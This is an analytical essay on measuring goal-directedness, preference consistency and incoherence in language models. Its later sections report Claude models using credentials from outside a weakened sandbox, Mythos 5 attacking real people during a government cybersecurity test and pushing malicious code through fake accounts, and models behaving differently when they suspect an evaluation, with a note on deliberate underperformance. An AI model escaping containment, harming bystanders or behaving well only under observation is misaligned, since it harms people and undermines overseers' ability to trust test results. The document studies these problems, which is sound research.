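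Some researchers define capability without using the word "tries". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol" and does not infer intentions from a model's output. This makes capability easy to observe, but only by equating it with performance. By this definition, a rat that knows the way through a maze has different capabilities depending on whether the maze contains food.

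### How well behaviour fits a goal

The earlier measures of goal-directedness look at how well a goal accounts for what a system does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the explanation that a system is a device, which turns inputs into outputs by a fixed rule, with the explanation that it is an agent, which chooses its actions to serve a goal. The method gives each explanation a starting probability and updates it as the system acts.

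*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Someone who finds that the tap marked "hot" runs cold will try the other tap, whereas a clockwork toy's wheels keep turning after they leave the ground.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) scores a system against any goal the observer chooses. The score measures how much better one can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues that goal with some degree of reliability than by assuming that it chooses at random. In the simplest case, the system has two options, one of which serves the goal better. A system that always picks the better option scores 1 bit, one that picks it 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.53 bits, and one that picks it half the time scores 0.

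Critics worry that attributing a goal to a system is only an interpretation. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an advantage of measuring goal-directedness relative to a candidate goal is that it makes this interpretation explicit. An observer can score the same behaviour against the goal of making paperclips and then against the goal of collecting stamps.

However, a system can fit a goal badly because it is incompetent. Suppose a keen beginner at chess repeatedly chooses between a good move and a bad one, and picks the good move 55 per cent of the time. The beginner scores about 0.007 bits for the goal of winning, while a bored expert who picks the good move 90 per cent of the time scores more than seventy times as much. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object that all three approaches therefore fail to isolate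 goal-directedness from capability. Tom Everitt co-wrote two of the three papers they criticise. The objection is weaker against Kenton and colleagues, who ask whether a system adapts rather than whether it succeeds, but a system also needs some ability to notice that the taps are the wrong way round.

### The share of its ability that a model uses

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They measure it as

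goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-capability score − random score)

The random score is what a system would get by choosing its actions at random, and the full-capability score is what the model would get if it fully used its capabilities. A model that does so scores 1, even if its capabilities are limited. A model that performs no better than chance scores 0, and one that performs worse gets a negative score. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's capabilities.

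Suppose that random choices earn 12 points on some task, and that two models do as follows:

| | Actual score | Full-capability score | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 15 | 16 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Stronger model | 16 | 18 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The stronger model does better at the task but uses a smaller share of its ability. A measure based on results alone would give it a higher score for goal-directedness.

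The tasks took place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could reason freely in writing before each action. In some tasks it could also measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

1. Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower out of two of them.
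2. Cognitive effort: given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
3. Plan and execute: work out the same division and then build it. One action in five goes wrong at random, and one status report in five comes with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
4. Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

To estimate a full-capability score, the researchers tested each model separately on the parts of each task. For information gathering, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The score was the average true height of the towers over 10,000 simulations. For the other tasks, they also tested how many arrangements the model could generate, how accurately it could evaluate an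 arrangement, whether it could pick the best one, and whether it could build a given pair of towers.

The experiments, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all far weaker than today's best. There were 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the measuring tasks, though the difference was too small to be certain.

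The models often fell short because they measured too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build something than when estimating a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

The measure also distinguished between models that would have ranked alike on task scores. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers when they had no other task, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they got lower scores for goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the same task but scored very high for goal-directedness, because they built as well when they also had to plan as when they only had to build.

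The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two other tests gave mostly the same order. One counted how many measurements a model took before giving its estimate of a single block, and the other recorded how readily it rebuilt a tower of 15 blocks that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues infer that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its score on information gathering slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered the score, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below its estimated ability.

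Everitt and colleagues also found no strong relationship between how capable the models were and how goal-directed they were. But with only eight models, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Whether the models tried at the subtasks

A model's score on a subtask also depends on how much of its ability it uses. Suppose a model would score 18 on the whole task at full capability but actually scores 15, and random choices score 12. The model uses half its ability, because it gains 3 of the 6 possible points above random. If it also underuses its ability slightly on the subtasks, the researchers may estimate its full-capability score at 16 and its goal-directedness at 0.75. If it underuses its ability equally on the subtasks and the whole task, they will estimate its full-capability score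 at 15 and wrongly conclude that it used all its ability.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge assuming that short subtasks demand less motivation than long tasks. They argue that the results support this assumption because, if it were false, either the models would have appeared fully goal-directed or the length of the text they had to process would have explained their decline, and neither happened. This is good evidence that the models tried harder on the subtasks than on the whole tasks, but not that they tried as hard as they could.

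The study uses the same task to measure capability and motivation. It measures capability by a model's errors in estimating the size of a single block, and motivation by how many measurements the model takes. But taking more measurements also reduces the errors. One measurement of an 8-centimetre block is typically wrong by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 by only about 0.2. A model that stops measuring early will therefore look less capable than it is.

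Underestimating a model's ability raises its goal-directedness score, so this error doesn't undermine the finding that most models score below 1. A score close to 1 is less informative, because a model that never uses its full ability would also score close to 1. The less goal-directed models took fewer measurements even when estimating a single block, so the real differences between models may be larger than the differences in their scores.

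The formula can also err in the other direction, by counting a lack of ability as a lack of motivation. A driver does mental arithmetic worse in heavy traffic than at a desk, even if the answer matters just as much. Similarly, a model may be able to do each part of a task but not to keep all the parts in mind. The models probably didn't just forget the plan, since the researchers' logs show that they nearly always knew to measure first and stack afterwards. Gemini 1.5 Pro even wrote down what it ought to do next. But a model that knows the plan may still be unable to carry it out while handling several demands at once.

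The researchers also excluded runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, which happened occasionally with the smaller models. Such a model may have been stuck in a loop or may have lost track of its goal. If it had lost track of its goal, excluding the run would have made the model look better than it was.

Finally, the formula measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be fully pursuing a different goal. The method is therefore still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone can't separate a planner from its goal. The experimenters supply a goal and assume that models try harder at short tasks, and their measurements of skill and motivation depend on both choices.

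*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses some of these problems by adding evidence from a model's internal representations. It argues that as systems become more capable, their success at a task becomes a weaker sign that they have the goals their developers intended, because a system with other goals may benefit from behaving well. A model whose only final goal was to make paperclips might build a high tower of blocks as an instrumental goal, to avoid being retrained. If it stacked the blocks perfectly, it would get full marks under Everitt and colleagues' formula.

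A survey of such measures, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), describes a test that Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. One part of it grades how firmly a system holds a purpose. A system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context or over a short period. This part tests whether a goal survives ambiguity and deliberate attempts to change it, which the block tasks barely test. But the grade again depends partly on capability, since a model that forgets its goal because of poor memory gets the same grade as one that gives it up readily.

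### Consistency of preferences in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that models already have, instead of supplying one. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and asked models again and again which of two they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and

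P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model chooses each half the time. If they differ by as much as the combined spread, it chooses the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

The researchers compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 academic subjects. The more capable models had firmer preferences, and a utility function predicted their answers better. They were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were circular. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

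This agrees with Jessica Taylor's expectation that more intelligent agents will come closer to having the orderly preferences of expected-utility theory. But better comprehension could produce much of the same trend. Suppose a small model and a large one rank three outcomes identically, and each compares the outcomes in pairs, giving the answer that fits its ranking with probability r, independently for each pair. The chance that its three answers form a circle is r(1 − r). If the small model's answers fit its ranking 75 per cent of the time, 19 per cent of its triples will be circular. If the large model's answers fit 99 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 1 per cent. The two models have the same preferences and differ only in their skill at reading and comparing. A consistency score can therefore partly reflect ability, just as a test score can partly reflect effort.

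The format of the questions also affects what the answers mean. Because the researchers combined the answers from both orders, a model that always chose the outcome listed first would appear indifferent, when it might not have considered the question. A forced choice also requires a model to favour one outcome even if it would have called the two equally good, so consistent answers could reflect a rule for breaking ties more than anything the model would work to bring about. The open-ended questions partly address this problem, but answering a question is still very different from pursuing an outcome through many steps and obstacles.

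Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar preferences. This is evidence against the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, at least among these models, but not against Bostrom's claim about which combinations are possible. It also gives little reason to think that intelligence itself makes goals more similar. Companies train their largest models on much of the same text and then train them to follow similar rules of conduct, so a larger model may learn more of what that training has in common.

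### Whether abler models make more coherent errors

Other research suggests that greater ability brings less consistency. For his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked some people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence. He asked others to rank the same list by coherence, meaning how well the pursuit of a single goal could explain each one's behaviour. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

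This was a small, informal survey of impressions. People know far more about the contradictions in a politician's life than in a worm's, and a worm does so few things that a simple goal can account for most of them. But the survey did raise the question of whether very capable AI models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, which researchers could test.

Hägele and colleagues (2026), with Sohl-Dickstein among them, tested it in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its errors into two parts:

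error = bias² + variance

A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has bias, while one whose readings scatter around the true weight has variance. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

They applied this to multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In all the tasks and models they measured, errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments. Larger models tended to make more coherent errors on easy questions, but on hard ones they were as incoherent as smaller models or more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steadily minimises a quantity. As the networks grew, bias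 fell faster than variance, so they learned what to aim at sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The paper concludes that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

Because incoherence is a proportion, it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. For example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
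| Smaller model | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Larger model | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |

The larger model has less bias and less variance than the smaller one, but variance makes up a larger share of its remaining error. That share alone doesn't show that variance has halved, which someone worried about accidents would want to know.

The ratio also takes the intended answer as its reference point, so it can't show whether a model is coherently pursuing something else. Suppose a model's only goal is to finish quickly, so it picks at random from the four answers to every question. If we represent each answer as a set of four probabilities, half of the model's squared error is variance. Its choices serve its own goal perfectly, but by this measure it is fairly incoherent. The same model would score 0 on Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness if its subtask results showed it could have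 done better than chance.

These studies seem to disagree about whether abler systems are more consistent, but they compare different things:

| Study | What it compares | What happens as ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | A model's answers to many different choices | Preferences become more consistent |
| Sohl-Dickstein | People's impressions of animals, humans, organisations and AI models | Behaviour seems less coherent |
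| Hägele and colleagues | Repeated attempts at the same task | Mixed, with errors often less coherent on hard tasks |
| Everitt and colleagues | Performance on a whole task and on its parts | No strong relationship |

A model can rank outcomes very consistently in pairwise comparisons and still stray from its goal during a long task. People often do this too. Someone may prefer a finished novel to an unfinished one all year, yet spend each day differently and never finish it. So Mazeika's and Hägele's findings can both be true. They would conflict only if both had measured how steadily the same models pursued a preferred outcome over the same long tasks.

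None of the four compares the content of a model's final goals with its ability, except for Mazeika and colleagues' finding about similarity.

### A propensity that fell while capability rose

Tests of how often models do something their developers forbid come closer to measuring the content of a model's motivation. In tests of its Claude models, Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from everything outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios. Two later models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.3 per cent and 3.1 per cent.

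Other evidence makes it very unlikely that the later models failed to get out because they were worse at it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every reported cybersecurity test, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 equalled or beat Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding security flaws. The independent evaluator METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

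From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, capability rose while the rate of this behaviour fell to about a twelfth. This is strong evidence that the two can change separately, and it counts against the idea that a more capable model must be more inclined to break out of its surroundings. It does not support the idea that intelligence makes models better behaved, because the models also differ in how Anthropic trained them. Mythos 5 was one of the most capable models of its time and had the worst record of the three.

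A propensity is not a final goal, however. When Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1, it found misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked, and judged that the model had been trying to complete the user's task and not pursuing a goal of its own. If the same was true in the sandbox, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 may have had the same goal and differed only in which means they would use. They would then share a goal if it is described as "finish the task", but not if it is described as "finish the task without using anything off limits".

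A model might also use forbidden means because it misunderstands the situation, which would be a failure of capability. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether it had misunderstood the situation by rerunning the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

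So the model could work out that an attack would do harm, but often didn't use that ability when pursuing a task. This resembles Stanovich's finding that people who reason well on request often don't do so otherwise. The experiments rule out only the simplest explanation, that the model couldn't recognize the danger. It may instead have lacked concern about harm, or failed to check for it at the right moment.

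### Models that suspect a test

A model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its propensities if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases. The 3.1 per cent in the sandbox could therefore reflect how the model behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

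The possible size of the problem follows from a simple sum. Let s be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, q the rate at which it misbehaves in those cases, and p the rate at which it misbehaves otherwise. The tester observes

observed rate = s × q + (1 − s) × p

Suppose the model also suspected a test in 96 per cent of the sandbox scenarios, which were a separate set of tests. If suspicion made no difference, the model would misbehave 3.1 per cent of the time whether or not it suspected a test. If it misbehaved 2 per cent of the time when it suspected a test, it would misbehave about 30 per cent of the time when it didn't. If it never misbehaved when it suspected a test, that last figure would be about 78 per cent. All three cases are consistent with the observed rate of 3.1 per cent, because the model would be unsuspecting in only 4 per cent of scenarios. Running more scenarios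 of the same kind would make the 3.1 per cent more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure whether models acted on it by examining their internal states as well as their words. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay by LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The essay complains that these figures don't show how the choices changed. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

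A model's belief that it is being tested could make it look better or worse than it would be in ordinary use. A model that expects someone to punish bad behaviour has reason to behave well in a test. But Mythos 5 used the belief that its targets were simulated as a reason to attack them, much as a player will shoot people in a video game. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. Their own case supports this advice, because the people were real and the model's reasons for thinking otherwise were invalid. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because we would expect it from both a well-behaved model and one that was pretending.

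XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident. They disagreed about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. Test awareness probably does not explain the whole fall from 39 per cent, unless it affected the newer models far more than it affected Mythos 5, which also often thought its surroundings were artificial. But nobody has published the comparison that would show how much of the fall it explains.

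Researchers could make that comparison by running the same scenarios in more and less realistic versions. Suppose greater realism cut the share of cases in which the model suspects a test from 96 to 60 per cent, and misbehaviour rose from 3.1 to 9 per cent. Solving the equation for both versions gives a misbehaviour rate of about 2 per cent when the model suspects a test and 19 per cent when it doesn't. The calculation relies on realism affecting behaviour only through suspicion, just as the experiments on paying people for IQ tests relied on pay affecting scores only through effort. A more realistic scenario might also offer a more tempting opportunity to misbehave, in which case the 19 per cent estimate would be too high.

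Better models will probably be harder to fool with realistic scenarios, so their motivations may become harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their propensities might change suddenly as they grow. Capability can also be mismeasured, because a model that deliberately underperforms will seem less capable than it is. If more capable models are also better at recognising tests and behave well in them, a study of many models would find that capability correlates with good behaviour, even if the models' conduct outside the tests had not improved.
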